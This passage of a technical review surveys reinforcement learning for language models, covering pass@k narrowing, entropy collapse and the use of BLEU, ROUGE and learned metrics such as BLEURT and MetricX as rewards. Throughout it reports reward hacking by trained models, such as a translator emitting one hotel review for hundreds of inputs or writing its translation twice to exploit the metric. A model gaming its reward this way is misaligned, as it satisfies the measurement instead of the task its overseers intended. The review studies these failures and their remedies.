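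Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models scored higher than the original models when given one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

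With so many attempts, a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the original model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. They also found that the original model gave high probability to the solutions the trained model wrote, so training had apparently not introduced a new way of reasoning. They compared six training algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO, and found little difference between them. The original model's pass@256 exceeded each trained model's pass@1 by 42.6 to 43.9 points. Training on solutions written by a stronger model, by contrast, raised success at every number of attempts.

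*What Broke & Why* (2026) similarly reports that reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points on a mathematics task but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

The answer seems to depend on the model that training starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the same checkpoint first had supervised training on worked solutions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Much of the apparent limit of reinforcement learning may therefore reflect how much the supervised stage had already added. In the arithmetic experiments of *Reasoning or Memorization?*, training with correct rewards took the Qwen model past the score it had reached before this training with the best of 16 attempts, but a Llama model did not get that far.

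The difference between sharpening and a new ability is also partly a matter of degree. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, and the model takes each one correctly with a probability of 0.1. It would find the whole solution on average once in ten billion attempts, too rarely for any practical test to detect. If training on easier problems raises each probability to 0.9, the model succeeds 35% of the time. Training has only made each step more likely, but for practical purposes the model can now solve a problem it couldn't solve before. Although REINFORCE cannot reinforce a text that it never samples, it can reinforce parts of that text when they occur in other samples.

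Yue and colleagues' conclusion is about the training methods of early 2025, applied to open models of up to 32 billion parameters. They suggest that longer training, better exploration and tasks with many rounds of interaction might lift the limit.

### Entropy collapse and its remedies

One reason that many attempts help less after training is that the attempts become more alike. Researchers call a rapid loss of variety entropy collapse. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derive when it happens. Rewarding an output that is already likely concentrates the distribution, and rewarding an unlikely one spreads it out. Under simplifying assumptions, the expected change in entropy is proportional to

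−Σ p(y)² · A(y) · (log p(y) − average log p)

where A(y) is the advantage. In the earlier example with texts A, B and C, the rarest text (C) earns the most, and the expression equals +0.034, so entropy rises at first. If C swaps rewards with A, the likeliest text, it equals −0.039, and entropy falls. A pretrained model is usually closer to the second case, because its likely answers tend to be its better ones. Some loss of entropy is therefore a natural result of learning, even with an exact gradient.

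Other losses come from the algorithm. PPO and GRPO often take several steps on the same samples, which amplifies the effect. Clipping holds back unlikely tokens sooner than likely ones. Many programs make this worse by storing log-probabilities in a 16-bit format, which can add rounding error. Petrenko and colleagues prove that this rounding inflates the measured ratio of new to old probabilities on average, so tokens gaining probability are clipped too early and tokens losing it are clipped too late.

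The remedies follow from these causes:

- Compute the probabilities at full precision. With numerical fixes alone, Petrenko and colleagues' model scored 79% on the standard tasks of AppWorld, a test of agents that operate everyday apps, and 71% on the harder ones. These were the best results at the time.
- Clip asymmetrically. A method called DAPO lets a probability fall by 20% but rise by 28% before clipping, so a token at 0.02 can reach 0.0256 instead of 0.024. ADAPO, which Petrenko and colleagues introduced, adjusts the limits during training to hold entropy near a target.
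- Change the advantages. Their other method, REPO, modifies each advantage to counteract the loss of entropy.

In their experiments, models that kept more entropy throughout training generally scored higher on the test. A late drop in entropy mattered little because the model had done most of its exploring by then. The models trained with these methods were also better at learning a new task afterwards.

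Lost entropy explains only part of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found. When they raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the original model's, it solved slightly more problems over many attempts, but still fewer than the original. Adding a small KL penalty during training left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Adding randomness after training cannot restore solutions whose probability has become negligible, so remedies have to be applied during training.

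### Controls that separate the explanations

A higher score after training is compatible with a useful reward, a peakier distribution, a habit from pretraining or a leaked test. A convincing study needs controls that tell these apart:

- A constant reward shows what REINFORCE does without any information about quality. It works only for methods whose baseline leaves something over, which rules out RLOO and GRPO.
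- A random reward does the same job for methods that compare outputs within a group, and BLEUBERI's developers used one to check their BLEU reward. It needs many runs, because results can vary as widely as Mao and colleagues' did, and the average matters more than the best.
- Several model families guard against a habit peculiar to one of them. Rahman and colleagues' results suggest choosing models that differ in what they studied before, since a new name does not guarantee a different history.
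- Test problems written or generated after the model's training data ended rule out memorised answers.
- A well-prompted starting model shows what is available without training. On *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a web page about their experiments, Shao and colleagues report that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over its default prompt, nearly as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the latter gets a few worked examples in its prompt.
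- Scores for one attempt and for many show whether training made correct answers more reliable, brought new problems within reach, or gained the first at the cost of the second.

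## What happens when the reward is word overlap, as in BLEU and ROUGE?

Even when the reward clearly causes the gains, the score can improve more than the text does. BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words an output shares with a reference, were among the first rewards used for text generators. MIXER's gains were in these same scores. When researchers in the 2010s also asked people to judge the outputs, people often did not rate the higher-scoring ones as better. A 2025 study that used BLEU as a reward had much better results, though partly for reasons unrelated to BLEU.

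### What BLEU and ROUGE count

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, introduced BLEU as a cheap substitute for human judgements of machine translation. It compares n-grams, which are runs of n neighbouring words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference, a rule known as clipping. Against the reference "the cat sat on the mat", the output "the the the the the the" therefore has a one-word precision of 2/6 instead of 6/6. The score is

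BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, is needed because precision alone does not penalise missing words. If the output has c words and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is larger than r and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise. With several references, an n-gram can match any of them, and r is the length of the one closest in length to the output.

Compared with the reference "the cat sat on the mat", the output "the cat sat on a mat" matches five of six words, three of five word pairs, two of four three-word sequences and one of three four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 1/12, and its fourth root, 0.537, is the BLEU score. "The dog sat on the mat" has the same counts and score, although it has the wrong animal and the first output only has a different article.

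*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced a family of similar measures for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. ROUGE originally emphasised recall, the share of the reference that appears in the output. Later papers often report F1, which combines recall with precision. The two outputs above also have the same ROUGE-L score, 0.833.

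### Why single sentences need smoothing

BLEU was designed to score a whole test set. It adds up the matches from all the sentences before computing each precision. A large set nearly always contains some matching runs of four words, but a single sentence may have none. For example, "A cat was sitting on the mat" is a sound paraphrase of the reference, but it shares no run of four words with it. Its four-word precision, p₄, is therefore zero, which makes its BLEU score zero.

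If a test set contained this paraphrase and "the cat sat on a mat", with the same reference for both, the pooled precisions would be 9/13, 5/11, 3/9 and 1/7, giving a BLEU score of 0.350. The paraphrase's partial matches count towards this score, but they do not count when each sentence is scored separately, which gives an average of 0.269.

REINFORCE needs a reward for each output. Filipek (2025) points out in *TensorBLEU* that one score for a whole batch would provide only a weak, averaged signal. But unsmoothed sentence-level BLEU often gives a good paraphrase the same zero as gibberish, because, as *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) notes, texts written independently rarely share exact runs of four words. A group of outputs that all score zero produces no update.

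Smoothing replaces the zeros with small positive values. Three common methods give the paraphrase quite different scores:

- Treating zero matches as 0.1 of a match gives 0.176.
- Treating the first zero count as half a match, the next as a quarter, and so on gives 0.263.
- Adding one to both the matches and the total for every n above 1 gives 0.357.

Google's researchers instead used their own sentence-level score, GLEU, for the translation system described below. GLEU pools all n-grams of one to four words and takes the smaller of precision and recall. The table compares these scores on five outputs, again with "the cat sat on the mat" as the reference.

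| Output | BLEU | BLEU, adding one | GLEU | ROUGE-L (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat on a mat | 0.537 | 0.639 | 0.611 | 0.833 |
| the dog sat on the mat | 0.537 | 0.639 | 0.611 | 0.833 |
| the cat sat on | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.556 | 0.800 |
| a cat was sitting on the mat | 0 | 0.357 | 0.318 | 0.615 |
| the mat sat on the cat | 0 | 0.537 | 0.611 | 0.667 |

Smoothing gives the paraphrase a positive reward, but "the mat sat on the cat" still scores higher than the paraphrase on all three alternatives to plain BLEU. Plain BLEU scores the unfinished sentence "the cat sat on" higher than either of the complete sentences above it. If a generator samples these five outputs, training on any of these scores will favour some of the wrong ones over the correct paraphrase.

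### Higher scores without better text

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes an early large-scale test. Google's researchers first trained the system with cross-entropy until it stopped improving, then on GLEU with a small amount of cross-entropy mixed in. For each sentence, they sampled 15 translations and subtracted the average reward from each translation's reward, which is in effect REINFORCE with a group baseline. They asked people fluent in English and French to rate French translations of 500 English sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

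| Translations | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Eight neural models combined, cross-entropy only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| The same, after training on GLEU | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

BLEU rose by 0.81 points, while the human rating stayed about the same. The researchers offered three possible reasons: the sample was small, the BLEU gain may have been too small for people to notice, and BLEU may not match what people value. The results don't show which of these is correct. The first neural system had scored 3.35 BLEU points higher than the phrase-based system, and its human rating was 0.59 higher. At that rate, another 0.81 points of BLEU would have added only about 0.14 to the rating. The researchers still doubted the method enough to leave it out of their experiments on Google's much larger production data.

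The BLEU gain was not very robust. For single models translating into German, training on the reward raised BLEU by about 0.4 on the development data but lowered it from 24.67 to 24.60 on the test data. For French, a better search achieved part of the gain without a reward. With a plain search for the most probable translation, the reward-trained model scored 32.0 on the development data and the cross-entropy model scored 30.3. With a search that also corrected for length and favoured translations covering the whole source sentence, their best scores were 32.2 and 31.4. Training on the reward had apparently taught the model to avoid leaving out or adding material, which the better search could partly do as well.

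The harm was much easier to see in summarisation. Paulus and colleagues used REINFORCE with a greedy baseline and ROUGE-L as the reward, and tested it on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
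| Both, in a mixed loss | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE-L had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but by far the least readable summaries. The model trained with the mixed loss had a smaller ROUGE gain but the best human ratings, slightly ahead of the model trained with cross-entropy.

One published example, from an article about a Formula One race that Jenson Button failed to start, shows how this happens. According to the reference summary, Lewis Hamilton had out-qualified and finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at every race that season. The ROUGE-trained model credited Button with this and ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." Its summary still scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the cross-entropy summary and 44.0 for the mixed one. The fragments contain many of the reference's words, and ROUGE does not measure whether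 those words form sentences or refer to the right person.

The kind of damage also depended on the ROUGE measure. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

ROUGE also gives a name or a key figure the same weight as "the". Pasunuru and Bansal measured what share of the important words in each article's summary their models recovered. They counted a word as important if it was in the answer to a fill-in-the-blank question about the article. Adding a ROUGE-L reward to cross-entropy raised the share from 59.4% to 60.7%. A version of ROUGE that gave important words more weight raised it to 64.7%.

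Later summarisers started from pretrained models and had less to gain from training on ROUGE. In *RewardsOfSum*, Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2021) trained one such model on nine datasets, using a mixed loss and updating only on outputs that scored higher than the greedy output. After full cross-entropy training, the ROUGE-L reward changed the ROUGE-L score by between −0.05 and +1.5 points. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, it raised ROUGE-L by 0.25 points but lowered ROUGE-2 by 0.4.

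These failures could be due to noisy training rather than the metric. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, largely ruled this out by optimising ROUGE without further training. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries of a Reddit post from a model trained with cross-entropy and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. As the number of samples grew, people's preference for the chosen summaries soon peaked and then fell. When they chose with reward models trained on human preferences, the peak came later and was much higher, although training hard enough against an early version of such a model also made summaries worse.

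Stiennon and colleagues also found that ROUGE became less informative as the summaries improved. When people compared two summaries from the cross-entropy model, the one they preferred had the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For summaries from a model trained with PPO on human preferences, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance. A reward model still matched people's choices on these summaries 62% of the time.

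The quality of the references is probably part of the reason. People preferred the PPO-trained models' summaries to the human-written references, and once outputs are better than the references, making them more like the references no longer improves them. The CNN and Daily Mail references, which Paulus and colleagues had trained on, were poor too. Stiennon and colleagues' raters gave them an average of 5.54 out of 7, compared with 6.23 for the first three sentences of the article. The researchers examined 20 cases in which raters strongly preferred the article's first three sentences, and in 10 of them the reference contained information that was not in the article.

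### BLEU as a reward for modern language models

After these results, BLEU seemed a poor choice for open-ended tasks, in which many different answers are acceptable. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested it on such tasks. They first checked how often BLEU agrees with people. From Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two language models, they took about 900 comparisons in which the user had chosen a winner. They had other language models write reference answers, then counted how often the user had preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score.

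| Method of choosing the better answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| The longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |

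The paper gives both figures for the larger reward model, the lower in its introduction and the higher with the detailed results. By either figure, BLEU with five references came within a few points of a model trained to predict human preferences. More references helped because they gave an acceptable answer more wordings to match.

Good references also had to be similar in length to the answers being scored. Gemini's references were about 4.5 times as long as those answers and Claude's were 1.6 times as long, which probably explains why Gemini's worked less well even though it is a strong model. Most n-grams in a much longer reference match neither answer.

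BLEU works better here than the cat example suggests because the answers are longer and differ in more ways. In one comparison, the user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The better answer had the same two language headings as the reference and the same correct figure of 6.1 billion. It scored 0.18, while the other answer scored 0.10. Matching words can indicate that an answer has the right facts and format, even if most of its wording is different.

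Chang and colleagues started with a pool of 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, and chose the 5,000 on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They trained with GRPO for one pass through these prompts, sampling eight answers to each and using smoothed BLEU as the reward. People wrote slightly under half of the references in the pool, and language models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. The table shows the average score on four tests of instruction following, judged by another language model.

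| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (for Llama, cross-entropy on the 50,000 prompts) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO, BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, 8-billion-parameter reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Cross-entropy on the references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Cross-entropy on the references, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

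The random reward is an important control because random rewards had greatly improved Qwen models in mathematics. Here they added only one point for the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so most of the 10.3-point gain with BLEU must come from the information in the score. BLEU also did nearly as well as the reward model for two of the three starting models. It is also much faster to compute, taking 0.0008 seconds per answer in a fast implementation, compared with 0.0393 for the smaller reward model.

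BLEU compares less favourably with cross-entropy. After one pass through the data, cross-entropy scored lower than BLEU on both Qwen models. But GRPO takes more update steps per pass, and when Chang and colleagues gave cross-entropy the same number of steps, it beat BLEU by 1.2 points on the larger Qwen model and by 3.9 on the smaller one. Both methods need the same references. These results support BLEU as a less resource-intensive alternative to a reward model, but they do not show that it is better than training on the references directly.

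BLEU training had some advantages over cross-entropy. The larger Qwen model wrote shorter and less repetitive answers, averaging 686 tokens, compared with 947 after one pass of cross-entropy. The BLEU-trained version also did better than the cross-entropy and reward-model versions on two of three tests of factual accuracy, and about as well as the reward-model version on the third. It showed no sign of the broken sentences that Paulus and colleagues had seen. However, it began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contained the word. Because this opening would rarely raise the BLEU score, Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency from pretraining.

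Two of the paper's authors also compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model, without knowing which answer came from BLEU training and which from the reward model. The first judged the BLEU-trained answer to be at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the second in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so two equally good models would score above 50%. If the second annotator called more than 5% of pairs ties, they preferred the reward model's answers more often. The annotators agreed only moderately when both chose a winner. They did not compare BLEU training with cross-entropy, so the human evidence does not settle that comparison either.

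### What had changed since 2016

Chang and colleagues credit their success to stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. Their experiments support these explanations to different degrees.

The evidence is clearest for the references. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 hard prompts, they trained the larger Qwen model on different sets of references:

| References | Average score |
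|---|---|
| Original mixture, partly written by people | 45.3 |
| Five references per prompt | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Training with Gemini's long references barely improved on the untrained model's score of 34.3. The references that best predict human preferences are not always the best for training. Training with five references per prompt did worse than training with the original mixture, which had one per prompt. Across the five models that supplied single references, the correlation between agreement with users and the trained model's score was only 0.34. References are now cheap to obtain. Collecting them from four commercial models for all 50,000 prompts cost about $352.

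Starting models are also much stronger now. The Qwen models could already write fluent answers, so BLEU was mainly needed for selecting among plausible texts. Llama-3.1-8B was weaker at following instructions, and Chang and colleagues first had to train it with cross-entropy. The Qwen models also had more room to improve than Google's 2016 system, because they had not yet had their main training in following instructions. Google's researchers had already trained their system on the reference translations until it stopped improving. This difference fits Kiegeland and Kreutzer's finding that rewards help most when the generator still has something to learn from them.

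The evidence that better algorithms helped is weaker. GRPO's group baseline reduces noise, but Google's researchers already used a group baseline with 15 samples in 2016. Chang and colleagues did not test an older algorithm on the same models, so GRPO's contribution is unclear. BLEUBERI's short training run may also have mattered. It lasted 1,250 steps, while Google's researchers trained on the reward for about 400,000, and Stiennon and colleagues' results suggest that overlap scores are most useful when optimisation is light.

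### Where overlap rewards still fall short

The choice of prompts mattered slightly more than the choice of references. With 1,000 prompts, the larger Qwen model scored 45.3 after training on the hardest ones, 40.7 on a random selection, 38.8 on those of medium difficulty and 33.4 on the easiest, where its answers already resembled the references. The score after training on the easiest prompts was slightly lower than before training. The choice of prompts made less difference when training used the reward model.

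BLEU scores matched human judgments poorly on mathematics and reasoning. One reason is that equivalent answers can be written differently, as with "x = 1/2" and "x = 0.5". Wrong answers can also closely match the reference. If a 50-token solution differs from the reference only in its final number, the four precisions are 49/50, 48/49, 47/48 and 46/47, and BLEU is 0.98. A correct solution by another method might score close to zero. When Chang and colleagues had the model reason before answering and applied BLEU only to the final answer, the average score on the four tests fell from 45.3 to 38.6, although those tests were mostly not mathematical.

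*Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) reports a related test on a two-billion-parameter model that answers questions about recorded speech. BLEU gave the best average score of several overlap rewards, including three kinds of ROUGE. But each reward did best on its own metric, usually with weaker results on the others, much as Ranzato and colleagues had found ten years earlier. These metrics all compare wording with a reference, so the average does not show whether people would find the answers better.

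## Do BERTScore and learned metrics such as COMET make better rewards?

BERTScore, COMET and similar metrics use pretrained language models to compare meanings instead of counting shared words. Generators trained with these metrics as rewards have produced summaries and translations that people preferred, which rarely happened with BLEU and ROUGE in the 2010s. But some have also learned to copy the source sentence, translate into the wrong language, or write the same hotel review for hundreds of different inputs. Adding simpler checks to the reward prevents many of these failures.

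### How BERTScore works

Li, Lei and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, set out the calculation of BERTScore, which has four steps:

1. Run the language model BERT on both texts to get a vector for each token that reflects its meaning in context.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every output token and every reference token. This is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
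3. For each reference token, find the highest similarity with any output token. The average of these values is the recall, R. Do the same for each output token to get the precision, P.
4. Combine the two as F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the reference is "the cat slept" and the output is "the kitten slept soundly". The table shows invented but plausible similarities.

| Output token | the | cat | slept |
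|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| kitten | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| slept | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| soundly | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The highest values in the three columns are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.90, so recall is 0.90. The highest values in the four rows are 0.95, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.60, so precision is 0.825. "Soundly" lowers the precision because nothing in the reference matches it well. F1 is 0.861, whereas unsmoothed BLEU would be zero because the texts share no pair of neighbouring words.

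An output with a wrong word can still get a high BERTScore, because words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors, even when swapping them makes a sentence false. If the output had "dog" instead of "kitten", and "dog" had a similarity of 0.80 with "cat", F1 would fall only to 0.846.

### Metrics trained on human ratings

BERTScore uses BERT as it is, while learned metrics are also trained on judgements of quality. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) describes how one such metric, BLEURT, was trained. BLEURT's developers first trained BERT on artificial examples to predict other measures, including BLEU and BERTScore, and then on human ratings of translations from WMT, an annual machine translation conference. The resulting model reads an output and a reference and returns one number.

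COMET also takes the source sentence as input. The related metric CometKiwi uses only the source and the output, so trainers can use it on text that has no reference translation. MetricX, from Google, works with or without a reference. BARTScore uses a pretrained generator called BART to measure how probable one text is given the other.

| Metric | What it compares the output with | Trained on human ratings |
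|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Reference | No |
| BARTScore | Reference or source | No |
| BLEURT | Reference | Yes |
| COMET | Source and reference | Yes |
| CometKiwi | Source | Yes |
| MetricX | Source, reference or both | Yes |

### BERTScore as a reward for summaries

Li and colleagues trained a small summariser with cross-entropy and then with self-critical training, the form of REINFORCE that uses the greedy output's score as the baseline. They compared BERTScore and ROUGE-L as rewards. The table shows results on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with BERTScore multiplied by 100. The last column gives the share of five-word sequences in the summaries that were repeats.

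| Training | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 62.77 | 29.46 | – |
| ROUGE-L reward | 60.11 | 33.89 | – |
| ROUGE-L reward and cross-entropy | 61.38 | 33.07 | 66.8% |
| BERTScore and ROUGE-L rewards | 65.01 | 33.61 | 50.4% |
| BERTScore reward and cross-entropy | 66.64 | 31.28 | 26.0% |
| BERTScore reward | 66.93 | 30.96 | 22.0% |

Training on ROUGE-L lowered BERTScore below its starting value, but training on BERTScore raised both scores. The model trained on BERTScore also stayed readable without cross-entropy in the loss, unlike the summarisers that Paulus and colleagues had trained on ROUGE. It also copied less from the articles. In its summaries, 41% of five-word sequences did not appear in the source, compared with 21% for the model trained on ROUGE-L and cross-entropy.

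People preferred the BERTScore model's summaries. Li and colleagues sampled 500 items and asked crowd workers to compare these summaries with those from the model trained on ROUGE-L and cross-entropy. For the news articles, the workers found the BERTScore summary more relevant in 48.7% of cases and less relevant in 38.5%, and more fluent in 54.0% and less fluent in 31.7%. They also rated the BERTScore model's summaries as more relevant and more fluent overall on Gigaword, a set of short texts with one-sentence summaries.

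Some of this advantage may come from a weak ROUGE baseline. Paulus and colleagues had blocked repetition while their system wrote its summaries, and Li and colleagues removed that block to see what training alone would produce. But repetition cannot explain the whole advantage. On Gigaword, the model trained on BERTScore and cross-entropy repeated more words than the ROUGE model (20.2% against 11.6%), yet the workers called its summaries more fluent about twice as often as less fluent. The workers never compared either model with the one trained on cross-entropy alone, so the experiment supports BERTScore over ROUGE-L as a reward but cannot show how much reward training itself improved the summaries in people's judgment.

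BERTScore also missed some awkward wording. One summary began "verbrugghe wins victory", where the ROUGE-trained model had written "takes victory". Both summaries scored 91.41.

### A hotel review that matches any reference

Translation experiments exposed more serious flaws. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation systems using each of six metrics in turn as the reward. They applied minimum risk training (MRT), with 12 candidate translations per sentence, to systems that had already finished cross-entropy training. The table shows how scores on English–German translation had changed when the reward metric reached its peak. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

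| Reward | Change in the rewarded metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | +13.4% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −574% |

The system trained on BLEURT had largely stopped translating. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it wrote the same German hotel review, which praised the location and the helpful staff. For another 386, it wrote the same review with one capital letter changed. The review scored 0.87 on BLEURT against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against a wish for sunshine. Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation. Training a German-to-English system on BARTScore produced another, the word "Mallorca!" repeated over and over.

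They traced the hotel review to the translation system's training data, which contained so many similar reviews that the system could easily produce this one. They suspect that BLEURT failed to penalise it because BLEURT's own training data had a related bias. They attribute BARTScore's failure to its method, because a metric based on a generator's probabilities tends to favour text that is easy to generate, such as a repeated word. In another version of the BARTScore experiment, they found endings that the system could add to a correct translation without lowering the translation's score.

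The failure also depended on the target language. Training on BLEURT left the other metrics steady or improved them when the systems translated into English, but those metrics collapsed when the systems translated from English into German or Chinese.

BERTScore caused no such collapse, but the English–German system also learned very little from it. BERTScore peaked after 100 steps with a gain of 0.7%, whereas BLEURT kept rising for 5,750 steps. Longer or stronger training might have exposed flaws in BERTScore too.

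Yan and colleagues tested two remedies on English–German translation. When they mixed cross-entropy into the loss with a weight of 0.4 to 0.6, scores on BLEURT, COMET and a similar learned metric improved while BLEU and BERTScore held steady. Training on BLEURT together with either BERTScore or COMET removed the universal translations that BLEURT alone had produced. A text has to score well on both metrics to earn a high combined reward, and the hotel review scored well on only one of them.

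The variety of the outputs confirms this. If each of the 3,003 test sentences has a different translation, the entropy of the outputs is log₂ 3003, or 11.55 bits. Human translations and the outputs of models trained on either combined reward reached 11.55 bits, while training on BLEURT alone gave 6.58, equivalent to about 96 equally common outputs. But Yan and colleagues had no human ratings of the new translations, and they note that comparing metrics cannot reveal a flaw that all the metrics share.

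### Rewards that need no reference

For many pairs of languages, too few human translations exist to provide references. A reference-free metric allows training on ordinary text in one language, but it also removes an important check on the output. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, used MetricX in this way to train language models on translation between many languages with GRPO, and describe several ways in which the reward failed:

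- The model copied or paraphrased the source sentence without translating it. An English paraphrase of an English sentence scored −3.08, on a scale from −25 to 0 where 0 is best, although the model's task was to translate into Chinese.
- The model translated into the wrong language. A Korean translation of the same sentence scored −2.36.
- The model added or left out material. A Chinese translation with an invented clause about training and competition scored −2.05, better than either of the others.
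- A small model with half a billion parameters wrote its translation twice. MetricX can also accept a reference after the output, so it apparently treated the second copy as a reference that the first matched perfectly. All of this model's outputs ended up in this form.

Liu and colleagues added two checks. A language identifier gives any output in the wrong language the minimum reward of −25. It first masks words from other languages, because outputs that mix languages can otherwise pass. The second check aligns words in the source with words in the translation. It works much like BERTScore across two languages: a multilingual model turns both sentences into vectors, and a program pairs tokens whose vectors match closely. Precision is the share of output tokens with a partner, and recall is the share of source tokens with one. An added clause lowers precision, and a missing one lowers recall.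 For an output in the right language, the reward is

MetricX score + 20 × alignment F1

The table shows the effect on LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a multilingual model with eight billion parameters. The BLEU column gives scores for translation from the main test languages, measured with spBLEU, a version of BLEU that uses one tokenizer for all languages.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | BLEU |
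|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.73 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.47 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.38 |
| MetricX and both checks | 4.4% | 65 | 18.11 |
| Human references | 0% | 62 | – |

Training on MetricX alone ruined the model. Adding the language check to the reward fixed the most obvious failure, but BLEU was still lower than before training. Only the reward with both checks improved BLEU, and it also brought the translations close to the length of the references.

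Across 1,414 language directions, the full reward raised average BLEU from 17.27 to 19.49 and the average rating by Gemini, Google's language model, from 57.25 to 67.03. Liu and colleagues got part of the BLEU gain without reinforcement learning. When they sampled 32 translations of each sentence, kept the one with the highest reward and trained on it with cross-entropy, BLEU reached 18.82.

Human judges then compared translations from the model before and after GRPO training, without knowing which was which. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model's translation in 42% of cases and the original's in 24%, and called 34% ties. For English to Kannada, they preferred the trained model's in 51% and the original's in about 10%. This is good evidence that a learned metric can improve translation without references, provided that other checks guard against the metric's worst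 flaws.

### Combining metrics and updating the reward

Even when references are available, training on a learned metric can move a model's translations away from them. In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models that reason before they translate. When COMET or CometKiwi was the only measure of quality in the reward, the reward stayed high but BLEU fell rapidly. They concluded that the model was writing vague paraphrases or copying words from the source. They then used the sum of BLEU and COMET as the reward for quality, and both scores rose in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. These models had first been given supervised training on about 7,000 worked examples, so the BLEU term may not fully explain the gains.

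Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner comparison in *RIVAL*. They trained a reward model to prefer strong translations over their own translator's output, then improved the translator with GRPO, and repeated the cycle. In one version, the reward model also learned to predict BLEU, and the reward included this prediction. The table shows English-to-Chinese results on WMT data.

| Stage | BLEU, preference reward | CometKiwi, preference reward | BLEU, with BLEU term | CometKiwi, with BLEU term |
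|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.50 | 65.41 | 31.50 | 65.41 |
| Round 1 | 33.34 | 69.64 | 34.76 | 69.12 |
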